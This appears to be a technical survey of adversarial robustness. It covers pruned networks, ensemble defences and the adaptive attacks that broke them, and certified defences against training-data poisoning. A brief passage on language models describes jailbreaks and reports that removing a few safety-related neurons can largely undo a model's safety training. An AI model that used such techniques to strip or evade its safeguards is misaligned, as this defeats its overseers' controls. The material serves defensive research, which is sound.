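Adversarial pruning looks for the weights that a network can lose with the least harm to its accuracy under attack. Let θ be the network's *p* weights and *s* the share to remove. A mask *m* has a 1 for each weight to keep and a 0 for each weight to remove, so it can contain at most *k* = *p*(1 − *s*) ones. The aim is to find

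$$m^* \in \arg\min_{\lVert m \rVert_0 \le k} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon} L(\theta \odot m,\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i)$$

where $\lVert m \rVert_0$ is the number of ones in the mask. For each mask, the inner maximum finds the most harmful change to every training image within the limit ε. The outer minimum then selects the mask with the lowest total loss under these attacks. Ordinary pruning has the same objective without the inner maximum.

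Even a layer of 100 weights has about 10²⁹ masks that keep exactly half of them, so practical methods have to choose a mask without trying them all.

### HYDRA

Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, replace the choice between 0 and 1 with an importance score for each weight, which training can adjust gradually. The method has five steps:

1. Train the full network with adversarial training.
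2. Give each weight a score proportional to its value, scaled separately for each layer.
3. Freeze the weights. Run the network with only the highest-scoring ones, attack it with PGD and adjust the scores to lower the loss on the attacked images. The researchers did this for 20 passes through the training data.
4. Remove the weights with the lowest scores.
5. Fine-tune the remaining weights with adversarial training.

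Suppose a layer has weights of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and HYDRA can keep two. At first it keeps 0.9 and 0.6, as a method that removes the smallest weights would. If the 0.9 weight mostly helps the attacker, its score falls. Step 3 also updates the scores of weights that are switched off, so the 0.3 weight can overtake the 0.9 weight and replace it in the network.

The table shows results for VGG-16, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy, the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. The attack is PGD with ε = 8/255, which can change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The unpruned network scored 82.7% / 51.9%.

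| Weights removed | HYDRA | Removing the smallest weights | Training a small network from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80.5% / 49.5% | 78.8% / 47.7% | 74.7% / 45.6% |
| 95% | 78.9% / 48.7% | 76.7% / 45.2% | 71.5% / 42.3% |
| 99% | 73.2% / 41.7% | 63.2% / 34.1% | 34.4% / 24.6% |

HYDRA lost less robust accuracy than the alternatives, but it still lost 2.4 points at 90% pruning and 10.2 at 99%. The starting scores were essential, since random ones gave a robust accuracy of about 45% at 90% pruning, no better than training a small network from scratch.

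The method can also preserve certified robustness. With randomised smoothing and a perturbation limit of 2/255, VGG-16 provably classified 61.1% of images correctly before pruning, 60.7% with 90% of its weights removed, and 54.4% with 99% removed.

In one experiment, pruning did add robustness. Sehwag and colleagues used HYDRA to remove half the weights of a normally trained VGG-16, without fine-tuning the rest, and robust accuracy rose from 0% to 43.5%. However, HYDRA chose which weights to remove by adversarially training the pruning mask, so the result does not suggest that ordinary pruning would have the same effect.

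### The 2024 benchmark

In *Adversarial Pruning*, Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) surveyed 26 methods, of which 15 prune after training, six before it and five during it. They found many of the original tests too weak. Only nine methods had originally been tested with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning and usually finds more adversarial examples than PGD alone. The other 17 had been tested mainly with PGD, though some of them predate AutoAttack. Three had been tested with fewer than ten PGD steps, and only HYDRA's original paper reported results for several perturbation sizes.

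The researchers found usable code for fewer than half of the methods. They pruned new models with those methods and tested the models with AutoAttack at 8/255. The table gives clean and robust accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. HARP learns which weights to remove and how many to remove from each layer. FlyingBird, from *Sparsity Winning Twice* (2022), removes and restores weights during training, so it has no unpruned model for comparison.

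| Method | Unpruned | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 81.3% / 49.5% | 83.4% / 45.4% | 83.4% / 45.7% | 83.1% / 45.5% |
| FlyingBird | – | 80.7% / 46.5% | 77.4% / 46.1% | 75.4% / 42.0% |
| HYDRA | 79.3% / 46.9% | 76.7% / 43.3% | 76.2% / 42.5% | 72.2% / 38.8% |
| Ye and colleagues | 79.1% / 44.4% | 80.5% / 43.7% | 79.3% / 42.6% | 71.2% / 37.2% |

Every pruned network in the table was less robust than its unpruned counterpart, where the table included one. HARP's clean accuracy rose while its robust accuracy fell, so a developer who tested only on ordinary images would have missed the drop.

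For four methods, the original papers reported PGD results between 1.7 and 6.4 points higher than the new AutoAttack results. Stronger attacks probably explain much of this difference, but some may come from retraining the models or from slightly different pruning rates.

These results are for removing single weights, which speeds up a network very little on ordinary hardware. Removing whole filters speeds it up more in practice but usually reduces robustness more. With 90% removed, HARP's robust accuracy was 41.6% for filters and 45.4% for single weights. Piras and colleagues also found that removing the smallest weights, using a rule that needs little computation to decide how many to take from each layer, beat some of the complicated methods.

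### Newer results

A small change in HYDRA's or HARP's scores can replace many of the weights in the mask. In *S2AP*, Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025) try to make the choice of weights more stable. At each step, they shift the scores in a harmful direction, compute the update at the shifted scores, and apply it to the original scores. This adds about 15% to the pruning time.

A ResNet-18 with 90% of its weights pruned by HARP reached 50.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 49.4% for the unpruned network. However, only the pruned network received another 100 passes of adversarial training, which used an extra technique known to improve robustness, so it is unclear which change improved accuracy.

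Small gains may also disappear in a different test. In the 2024 benchmark, removing 90% of ResNet-18's weights with HARP raised its robust accuracy on pictures of house numbers from 42.1% to 45.4%. In the *S2AP* tests, which started from the same unpruned accuracy, the same method lowered it to 40.1%.

The losses were much larger on ImageNet. Even with the new technique, HARP's robust accuracy fell from 36.8% to 25.6% with 90% of the weights removed. The researchers also pruned a vision transformer, which they describe as the first such test on this type of network. Its robust accuracy was 27.9% with 20% of the weights removed, but they give no figure for the unpruned transformer.

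#### Language models

For language models, the comparable threat is a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) proposes pruning these models to make them safer and more robust. Pruning can also be used as an attack. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) point out that safety behaviour may depend on very few neurons, so removing those neurons largely undoes it. They fine-tuned four models to depend less on such neurons, and this fine-tuning lowered the success rates of some attacks by up to 90% and also helped against many jailbreaks.

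### What a developer can claim

Pruning 90% of the weights in the benchmark table's HARP network reduced its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 49.5% to 45.4%, so it kept about nine-tenths of its robust accuracy. The robustness came from adversarial training, and the pruned network still misclassified more than half of the attacked images.

To show that pruning added robustness, a developer would need to give an unpruned network the same additional training and test both networks with the same attacks and perturbation size. The pruned network's accuracy under attack would have to be higher by more than the normal variation between training runs. If the developer pruned a normally trained network only to reduce its size, there is no good reason to expect it to withstand a strong attack.

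A robustness claim also has to include the perturbation size, because the ranking of methods depends on it. Piras and colleagues found that, of the three leading methods, HARP was the most robust against small changes, FlyingBird against changes around 8/255, and HYDRA against larger ones. A result at 8/255 doesn't show whether a network can withstand a sticker on a road sign, which changes a few pixels by far more than eight intensity levels.

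## Ensembles against adversarial examples

To fool an ensemble, an attacker must change the input in a way that fools enough of its members at once. The difficulty depends on how the ensemble combines its members' answers and how often the members fail together.

### Averaging, voting and random choice

Most ensembles average their members' outputs. If $F^k(x)$ lists the probabilities that member *k* gives each class for an input *x*, an ensemble of *K* members outputs

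$$F(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} F^k(x)$$

and the class with the highest average is its answer. In a vote, each member's top class counts once, and the most common class wins. A randomised ensemble picks one member at random for each input and uses only that member's answer, so the attacker can't know in advance which network will decide.

If an ensemble averages its members' probabilities, a single overconfident member can determine the result. Suppose two members assign a picture of a stop sign a 60% probability of "stop" and 40% of "speed limit", and an attacker causes the third to assign 5% and 95%. The averages are 42% and 58%, so the ensemble outputs "speed limit", although a majority vote would have chosen "stop" by two to one.

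Now suppose that an attack fools each of three voting members on 30% of inputs, always into the same wrong class. If the members fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on an input is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216. With 11 independent members, a majority would fail on only 7.8% of inputs, which explains the appeal of the idea. But the result depends on how the failures overlap:

| Overlap between the three members' failures | Inputs on which the majority is wrong |
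|---|---|
| Independent | 21.6% |
| All three fail on the same inputs | 30% |
| Exactly two fail on each affected input | 45% |

In the last row, the members make a total of 90 errors per 100 inputs, with two members wrong on each of 45 inputs. This makes the vote less reliable than any single member.

### Why attacks transfer

An adversarial example transfers if it fools a model other than the one the attacker used to make it. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests whether pictures altered to fool the image classifier ResNet-50 also fool other networks. Each colour value could change by up to 16/255, twice the usual limit in tests of defences. The table shows the share of 1,000 altered pictures that each network misclassified. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks like ResNet-50, while Swin and ViT are vision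 transformers.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Swin | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten plain gradient steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 15.7% | 7.5% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 28.1% | 14.5% |
| GRA, a stronger attack | 97.5% | 84.6% | 81.9% | 70.9% | 46.3% |

Attacks transferred less well to the transformers, which is a reason to mix architectures in an ensemble. Better attacks removed much of that advantage, so a developer who measures transfer with a plain attack will underestimate how well attacks can transfer.

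Networks that learn the same task from the same data tend to learn similar features, so a change to the input that raises one network's loss often raises another's. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, add that each network is vulnerable to changes in many directions, so the vulnerable directions of two networks are likely to overlap.

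An attacker who has the weights of all the members doesn't have to rely on transfer. They can look for one change δ that raises the members' total loss:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K} L\big(F^k(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

An attacker who has the weights of an ensemble's members can follow the sum of their gradients at each step of the attack. An attacker without the weights can do the same with substitute models. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) reports that attacks built on more substitute models transferred better to eight other networks, although the gains levelled off.

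### Spreading the members' wrong answers

In diversity training, the developer trains all the members together and adds a loss term that rewards differences between them. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which the members should agree on the correct class but spread the remaining probability differently. An attack that pushes one member towards "cat" might then push another towards "truck".

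The adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) regulariser removes the correct class from each ensemble member's output and rescales the other probabilities to a vector of length 1. The diversity *D* is the squared volume that these vectors span. For two members, *D* = 1 − *c*², where *c* is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. If, for a picture of a dog, one member gives "cat" 0.2 and "truck" 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.2, then *c* is 0.8 and *D* is 0.36. If one member put all its remaining probability on "cat" and the other on "truck", *D* would be 1.

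Training minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_k - \alpha H(F) - \beta \log D$$

where $L_k$ is the ordinary loss of member *k* and *H*(*F*) is the entropy of the averaged output, which grows as probability spreads over more classes. Pang and colleagues proved that without the entropy term, the best solution puts all the probability on the correct class and leaves nothing to spread. They used α = 2 and β = 0.5.

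They tested an ensemble of three small networks on CIFAR-10 with a ten-step PGD attack. When the attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, ADP raised the ensemble's accuracy from 23.4% to 48.4%. At a limit of 0.02, it raised accuracy from 6.6% to 30.4%. The ensemble's error rate on ordinary pictures fell slightly, from 6.8% to 6.6%, although each member's own error rate rose by about a percentage point. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy at the 0.01 limit rose less, from 11.7% to 18.3%.

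Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, suspected that the attacks had stopped too early. They took the trained CIFAR-10 ensemble that Pang and colleagues had released and strengthened the attack in stages, keeping the limit at 0.01:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation, ten steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
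| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per picture | 7% |
| Adding an attack that starts from a misclassified picture and moves towards the original | 5% |
| Repeating that attack on the remaining pictures | 0% |

The limit of 0.01 is about 2.5/255, so the ensemble had no measurable robustness even to very small changes. Like stochastic activation pruning, ADP training had only made adversarial examples harder to find. One likely reason is that the regulariser controls the members' outputs only for the training pictures. Members whose wrong answers differ on those pictures can still agree on a wrong answer for an altered picture.

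Two other ensembles in the same study of 13 defences also failed. In one, each member made a different yes-or-no decision about the classes, and the ensemble decoded the combined results. Its accuracy at a limit of 0.031 fell from a reported 57% to below 5%. The other, EMPIR, took a vote among networks that stored numbers with different precision. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of its members' outputs and reduced its accuracy to 1.5% at the same limit.

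### Turning the gradients apart

Kariyappa and Qureshi tried to make the members vulnerable to different changes. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of member *a*'s loss with respect to the input. Their gradient alignment loss (GAL) is

$$\text{GAL} = \log \sum_{a<b} \exp\left(\frac{\langle g_a, g_b\rangle}{\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two members' gradients. The formula is a smooth approximation of the largest cosine among all pairs, so training puts the most weight on the pair whose gradients are most closely aligned. For three members, GAL is 2.10 if all the gradients point the same way and 1.10 if they are perpendicular. Training minimises the members' average loss plus λ × GAL, with λ = 0.5.

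The researchers considered only black-box attackers who know the training data and the network design but not the weights. These attackers train five networks of their own, make adversarial examples against those, and hope that the examples also fool the target. The table gives the accuracy of an ensemble of five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 under the most successful of five such attacks. Ensemble adversarial training means training on adversarial examples made against a separate, fixed network.

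| Training | Ordinary pictures | Limit 0.03 | Limit 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9% | 8.6% | 3.2% |
| GAL | 84.0% | 50.0% | 11.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 87.9% | 65.9% | 30.5% |
| Both | 84.7% | 71.3% | 46.3% |

GAL helped considerably at the smaller limit, but adversarial training alone helped more and reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures less. Combining the two gave the most robust results. Kariyappa and Qureshi left open whether attacks would transfer better if the attacker also trained a diverse ensemble, which an attacker who knew about the defence would probably try.

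A joint attack is possible even when the members' gradients are perpendicular. For example, if one member uses only the left half of a picture and another uses only the right half, their gradients are perpendicular. But an attacker who may change every pixel by ε can alter both halves at once and affect each member as strongly as if it were the only target.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) lists GAL among the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, but GAL was not one of the 13 defences in Tramèr and colleagues' study. GAL's results are still evidence only about transferred attacks.

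Later methods also try to control other properties. *Learning from Peers* (2025) describes several, including TRS, which combines perpendicular gradients with smoother members, whose outputs change less when the input changes. However, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that smoothing makes each member more robust but also makes the members more alike, so attacks transfer between them more often. A proposed remedy, LOTOS, improved robustness to black-box attacks.

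### Ensembles of weak defences

A developer might also combine different defences, hoping that each stops attacks that the others miss. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three such combinations against an attacker who knew about them, and the attacker defeated all three.

One combination, feature squeezing, runs the classifier on the original picture, a copy with fewer colour levels and a smoothed copy, and flags the picture as adversarial if the outputs differ too much. Its inventors had reported 99.74% detection accuracy against attackers who did not know about it. Warren He and colleagues found a successful attack for every picture they tried. The table gives the average change they needed, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes to all pixel values, which range from 0 to 1.

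| Defence | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Fewer colour levels | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Smoothing | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Combination with an alarm | 4.76 | 0.601 |

He and colleagues call all these changes small, but the 4.76 for digits corresponds to a typical change of 0.17 per pixel, which a person could see. The CIFAR-10 result is stronger evidence, because 0.601 corresponds to about 0.01 per value. Oddly, fooling the combination on CIFAR-10 took less change than fooling colour reduction alone, even though a picture that gets past the combination would nearly always fool the reduced-colour copy too. The attack on colour reduction alone was probably not the best possible.

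Another combination used a general digit classifier and 20 specialists, each trained on a subset of the classes. He et al. attacked it by making every member that could recognise the attacker's chosen class agree on that class. This took a change of 2.50, 81% more than was needed to fool a single network.

The remaining combination joined three detectors of adversarial examples that different teams had designed independently. It flagged an input if any one detector did, but evading all three took a change of only 0.18, compared with 0.11 for an undefended network. One reason is that examples designed to evade either of two detectors also evaded the third at least 92% of the time. Examples designed to evade the third transferred to the other two only 18–21% of the time, so the detectors did differ, but not enough to stop an attack on all three at once.

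*ATHENA* (2020) argues for using many more weak defences, on the grounds that two or three image alterations cannot cover every attack. It trains each member on pictures altered in a different way and combines the members' outputs, for example by vote. But adding members is not enough by itself, since the digit ensemble that He and colleagues defeated had 21.

Developers of language models face the same question when they stack several safeguards against jailbreaks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) treats such a stack as an ensemble and tests all but one of the safeguards against attackers who know which safeguard they face. The researchers could not test the remaining one this way within their budget.

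### Randomised ensembles

Random choice can help if no single change fools every member. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when this is true for two members. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can make each member wrong. Let *r* be the share on which the attacker can fool either member, but not both with the same change. Choosing between the members at random beats always using the better one only if *r* is greater than the difference between $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$. The best choice is then an even split, and the attacker succeeds with probability

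$$\eta = \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_1 + \eta_2 - r)$$

For example, if the attacker can fool each member on 50% of inputs and *r* is 20%, the success rate falls from 50% to 40%. Even if the members shared no weaknesses, the rate could not fall below 25%, because the attacker could always target one member and hope that the ensemble picks it.

Pinot and colleagues proposed a randomised ensemble in 2020 that seemed to do much better. They trained one member adversarially and the other on adversarial examples made against the first. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, an ensemble of this kind built from ResNet-20 networks kept 61.1% accuracy under a PGD attack on the members' average loss, compared with 45.7% for a single adversarially trained network.

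Dbouk and Shanbhag showed in 2022 that an attack on the members' average loss can miss effective changes to the input. The average loss behaves like the loss of a classifier that is not in the ensemble, and the change that best fools this classifier may fool none of the actual members. Their own attack, ARC, adjusts the change to fool each member in turn and keeps each adjustment if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise.

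Under ARC, the ensemble's accuracy fell to 40.7%, below that of the single network. The same happened with all five network designs tested on CIFAR-10. An attacker could fool the added member on every input, so $\eta_2$ was 1. By the formula, *r* would then have had to exceed 45.7% for random choice to help, so the best policy was to always use the adversarially trained member.

Another of their tests shows why low transfer is not enough. Three networks trained with DVERGE, a diversity method, were each right about 87% of the time on examples made against the others, but always wrong on examples made against themselves. If every change could fool only one member, a random choice among the three would be right about two-thirds of the time. Accuracy was 43.4% under PGD but only 14.9% under ARC, so a single change often fooled more than one member even though examples made against one rarely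 transferred.

### The multi-scale ensemble

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, built an ensemble inside one network. The network receives each picture as a stack of four copies at different resolutions, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. A rule called CrossMax combines the answers of small classifiers attached to the network's intermediate layers. The researchers had noticed that an attack on the final layer often left the earlier layers' answers correct.

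CrossMax is meant to stop one layer or class from dominating. In this invented example, an attacker has raised member C's score for "speed limit":

| Member | Stop | Speed limit | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 3.3 | 8.3 | 1.0 |

Averaging the scores would give "speed limit". CrossMax first subtracts each member's highest score from every score in its row, which turns C's scores into −20, 0 and −20. It then subtracts the highest remaining value in each column from that column and takes the column's median. The medians are 0, −2 and −1, so the answer is "stop". When the answers come from different layers of one network, CrossMax takes a high-ranking score, such as the third highest, instead of the median.

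Without adversarial training, the largest version reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, which would have matched or beaten the best adversarially trained networks. A plain average of ten ordinary networks fell to about 0% at the same limit.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its official code and attacked it on 100 images from each dataset. They found that the random changes and CrossMax made the gradients misleading, so they designed the attack against a version that used a plain average and then transferred it to the real defence.

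| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Transferring from the version with a plain average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging gradients over random runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a similar attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The final CIFAR-10 figure is far below the 44–50% that the unpruned, adversarially trained networks in the 2024 pruning benchmark scored under AutoAttack at the same limit.

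An earlier version of the re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero because of a programming error. Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that each of up to 20 attack rounds started from the previous round's altered image, so the total change could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues corrected the error, and the table shows the new results.

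Fort reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that uses all 54 layers. The 72% result came from a larger model that combined three such ensembles and was not public, so the corrected figures do not apply to it directly. Fort also argues that some successful attacks change what people see. At a lecture, most of the audience chose the same wrong class as the model for two altered pictures, but two pictures are too few to show how often this happens.

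### Where ensembles can still help

The evidence for ensembles is strongest against attackers who must rely on adversarial examples transferred from other models. This evidence includes the GAL results and *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), which found that an adversarially trained ensemble was the strongest defence it tested against transferred attacks on network intrusion detection. The members of that ensemble were decision trees, not neural networks. These tests do not cover black-box attackers who can query the ensemble itself.

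Ensembles can also add robustness when their members are adversarially trained. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, conclude that most ensemble defences remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Their improved ensembles of yes-or-no classifiers resisted such attacks better than ordinary ones, and adversarial training designed for these ensembles helped further. MRBoost trains members to make up for one another's weaknesses under attack, and the resulting ensemble is more robust than a single adversarially trained network of the same design.

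Disagreement among an ensemble's members can flag an adversarial input even when their combined answer is wrong. Pang and colleagues found that their diversity measure helped to separate ordinary pictures from adversarial ones, but they did not design the attacks to evade it. Attackers who know about such a check can include low disagreement in their objective. When He and colleagues attacked feature squeezing on CIFAR-10, the altered pictures produced less disagreement than the originals, with average scores of 0.168 and 0.225. Checking for disagreement can catch careless or uninformed attackers, but low disagreement is not evidence that an input is safe.

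### The cost in computation

Averaging and voting require every member to process every input, so an ensemble of five equal networks needs about five times the computation of one. Diversity training adds little to the members' training time. With five members, ADP lengthened each pass through the data from 204 to 227 seconds. The multi-scale ensemble needs only one run of a single network, and a randomised ensemble runs one member per input, although it must store them all.

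Dbouk and Shanbhag estimated that the most robust averaging ensembles need four to five times as much computation as a single network. They also found that a larger, adversarially trained network could match MRBoost's robustness with the same computation. Their randomised method, BARRE, reached similar robustness with a fraction of that computation. A fair test of an ensemble therefore compares it with one adversarially trained network that uses as much computation as all the members together.

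## Ensembles whose resistance can be proved

Stronger attacks broke many ensembles that had seemed to resist adversarial examples. A certificate is a proof that rules out such failures within a stated limit. The best-known certificates for ensembles concern poisoned training data, because a defender can control how many of the ensemble's members train on each example.

### Deep Partition Aggregation

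Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced the basic method, known as DPA:

1. Split the training data into *k* parts by a fixed rule that depends only on the example itself. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values, divided the sum by *k* and used the remainder as the number of the part.
2. Train one model on each part, with a fixed order of examples and a fixed random seed, so that the same part always produces the same model.
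3. Give each new input to all *k* models and return the class with the most votes. In a tie, the class with the lower number wins.

The rule in step 1 must not depend on an example's position in the dataset. If the defender assigned examples to the parts in rotation, one extra example at the start would move all the later ones to different parts and could change every model.

The proof follows from counting votes. Suppose an attacker inserts or deletes one training example. Only one part changes, so only one model can change its vote. At worst, that model switches from the leading class to the runner-up, which takes one vote from the leader, gives one to the runner-up and narrows the lead by two. After *r* insertions or deletions, the lead has shrunk by at most 2*r*. The prediction for an input *x* therefore survives any attack of size up to

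$$\bar\rho(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\left(n_{c'} + t_{c'}\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $n_c$ is the number of votes for the winning class *c*, $n_{c'}$ the number for another class, and $t_{c'}$ is 1 if that class would win a tie against *c* and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down.

When 50 models vote 34 to 16, the leading class is ahead by 18 votes. If it also wins ties, the prediction survives any 9 insertions or deletions. Nine changes can at worst make the vote 25 to 25, which the leader still wins, but a tenth could make it 24 to 26. If the other class won ties, the prediction would be guaranteed to survive only 8 changes.

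Replacing an example can change the votes of two models. The altered image may have a different pixel sum and be assigned to a different part, so one model loses the original and another receives the altered copy. The same ensemble is therefore safe against 9 insertions but only 4 replacements.

The defender can use this result without clean data. If models trained on suspect data vote 34 to 16, removing any nine training examples would not have changed the ensemble's answer, even if an attacker had inserted all nine. The answer may still be wrong because of ordinary model error.

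### Certified accuracy and its cost

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly with a certificate of at least a given size. The table's last column gives the largest attack, counted in insertions and deletions, at which Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images.

| Dataset (training images) | Parts | Average accuracy of one member | Clean accuracy of the ensemble | Attack size |
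|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (60,000) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits (60,000) | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| German road signs (39,209) | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German road signs (39,209) | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

On CIFAR-10, nine images are about 0.02% of the training set, and the ensemble gives up a lot of accuracy for its provable resistance. It is right only 70% of the time even without an attack, while the ordinary ensemble that Pang and colleagues trained on the whole dataset, with a different network design, was right about 93% of the time.

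No certificate can exceed *k*/2, so more parts allow larger certificates but leave each member with less data. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble with 250 parts certifies 34.0% of the images against 20 insertions or deletions, while one with 50 parts certifies 19.4% but is more accurate on clean data. A defender therefore has to decide how large an attack to expect before choosing *k*.

Much better results are possible if the attacker can change only labels. All members can then learn general image features from the whole unlabelled dataset, and each uses only the labels in its own part. The rule for splitting the data ignores labels, so changing a label affects only one part. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, this version had a clean accuracy of 89.0% and certified at least half of the images against 392 changed labels. It gives no guarantee against an attacker who can alter or add images.

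These figures assume that the attacker can poison the data differently for each test image, but a real attacker has to choose one poisoned dataset for all of them. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) therefore calculate the largest number of predictions that a single attack can change.

### Finite Aggregation and run-off votes

In DPA, an attacker can poison a part whose model votes for the leader, which narrows the lead by the full two votes. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, make this harder by splitting the data into *kd* small parts and sending each part to *d* of *kd* models. Each model still learns from about 1/*k* of the data, but each example now reaches *d* models, which rarely all vote the same way.

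If *k* is 50 and *d* is 16, there are 800 models. Of the 16 models that use a certain part, ten vote for the leader, four for the runner-up and two for other classes. Poisoning that part can narrow the lead by at most 10 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 22 votes, because changing the votes of the four models that already support the runner-up can't narrow it further. If all 16 had voted for the leader, the lead could have narrowed by 32.

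On CIFAR-10 with *k* = 50, the share of images certified against ten insertions or deletions rose from 46.4% under DPA to 48.9% with *d* = 16 and 50.3% with *d* = 32. Clean accuracy hardly changed, but training takes *d* times as much computation.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) improves the vote instead of the split. All models vote once, and then those that chose neither of the top two classes vote again for whichever of the two they score higher. Suppose that 50 models give "stop" 22 votes, "speed limit" 16 and "warning" 12. Under DPA, with ties going to "stop", the certificate is 3. In the run-off, ten of the twelve "warning" models prefer "stop", which wins by 32 to 18. If "stop" would also easily beat "warning", the attack that needs the fewest changes is to get both rivals past "stop" in the first round. This takes six changes, which leave "stop" with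 16 votes and each rival with 17, so the certificate rises to 5.

The run-off needs no extra training. With 250 parts of CIFAR-10, training took about 3 hours, compared with 47 hours for Finite Aggregation with *d* = 16. Adding a run-off to Finite Aggregation at that setting raised the share certified against 50 changes from 15.8% to 20.5%.

Rezaei and colleagues got their highest figures by also training several models on each part and averaging their scores. With CIFAR-10 split into 50 parts, this certified 52.7% of images against ten changes with 16 models per part and 61.5% with 32. On road signs, the same doubling raised the share only from 77.8% to 77.9%. Such a large gain on only one dataset is surprising, and the 61.5% needs confirmation.

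### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a learner needs *n* clean examples to predict accurately, a dataset of *N* examples can tolerate a number of poisoned ones proportional to *N*/*n* and no more. If this is true, DPA and Finite Aggregation are within a constant factor of the best possible defense when their members use the most data-efficient learning method. A defender would then gain most from members that need fewer examples.

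Recent results fit this idea, although their tasks differ too much for a single ranking. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) adapts pretrained models with a few labelled examples. On the image dataset CIFAR-FS, it certifies 96% accuracy against three poisoned examples, compared with about 60% for DPA. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) deals with networks that classify linked items. Splitting the labels into 100 parts reduced clean accuracy to just over 20%, and training on unlabelled items as well restored it to 70–80%. When the attacker could change both labels and links, almost no useful guarantee remained, even against a single change.

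*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) drops DPA's assumption that one bad label is enough to change a member's vote. It calculates how many labels the attacker has to change for each member. Suppose ten members vote 6 to 4 and ties go to the leader. The attacker has to switch two members, which DPA counts as two changed labels. If switching each member takes at least five changed labels, the attacker needs at least ten, and the number of changed labels the ensemble is certified to withstand rises from 1 to 9.

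On CIFAR-10, this calculation with ten parts certified the median image against up to 26.5% more changed labels than the older one did with 1,000 parts. A defender may therefore need far fewer members. But the exact calculation covers only changed labels and applies to infinitely wide networks, while ordinary networks require a looser bound.

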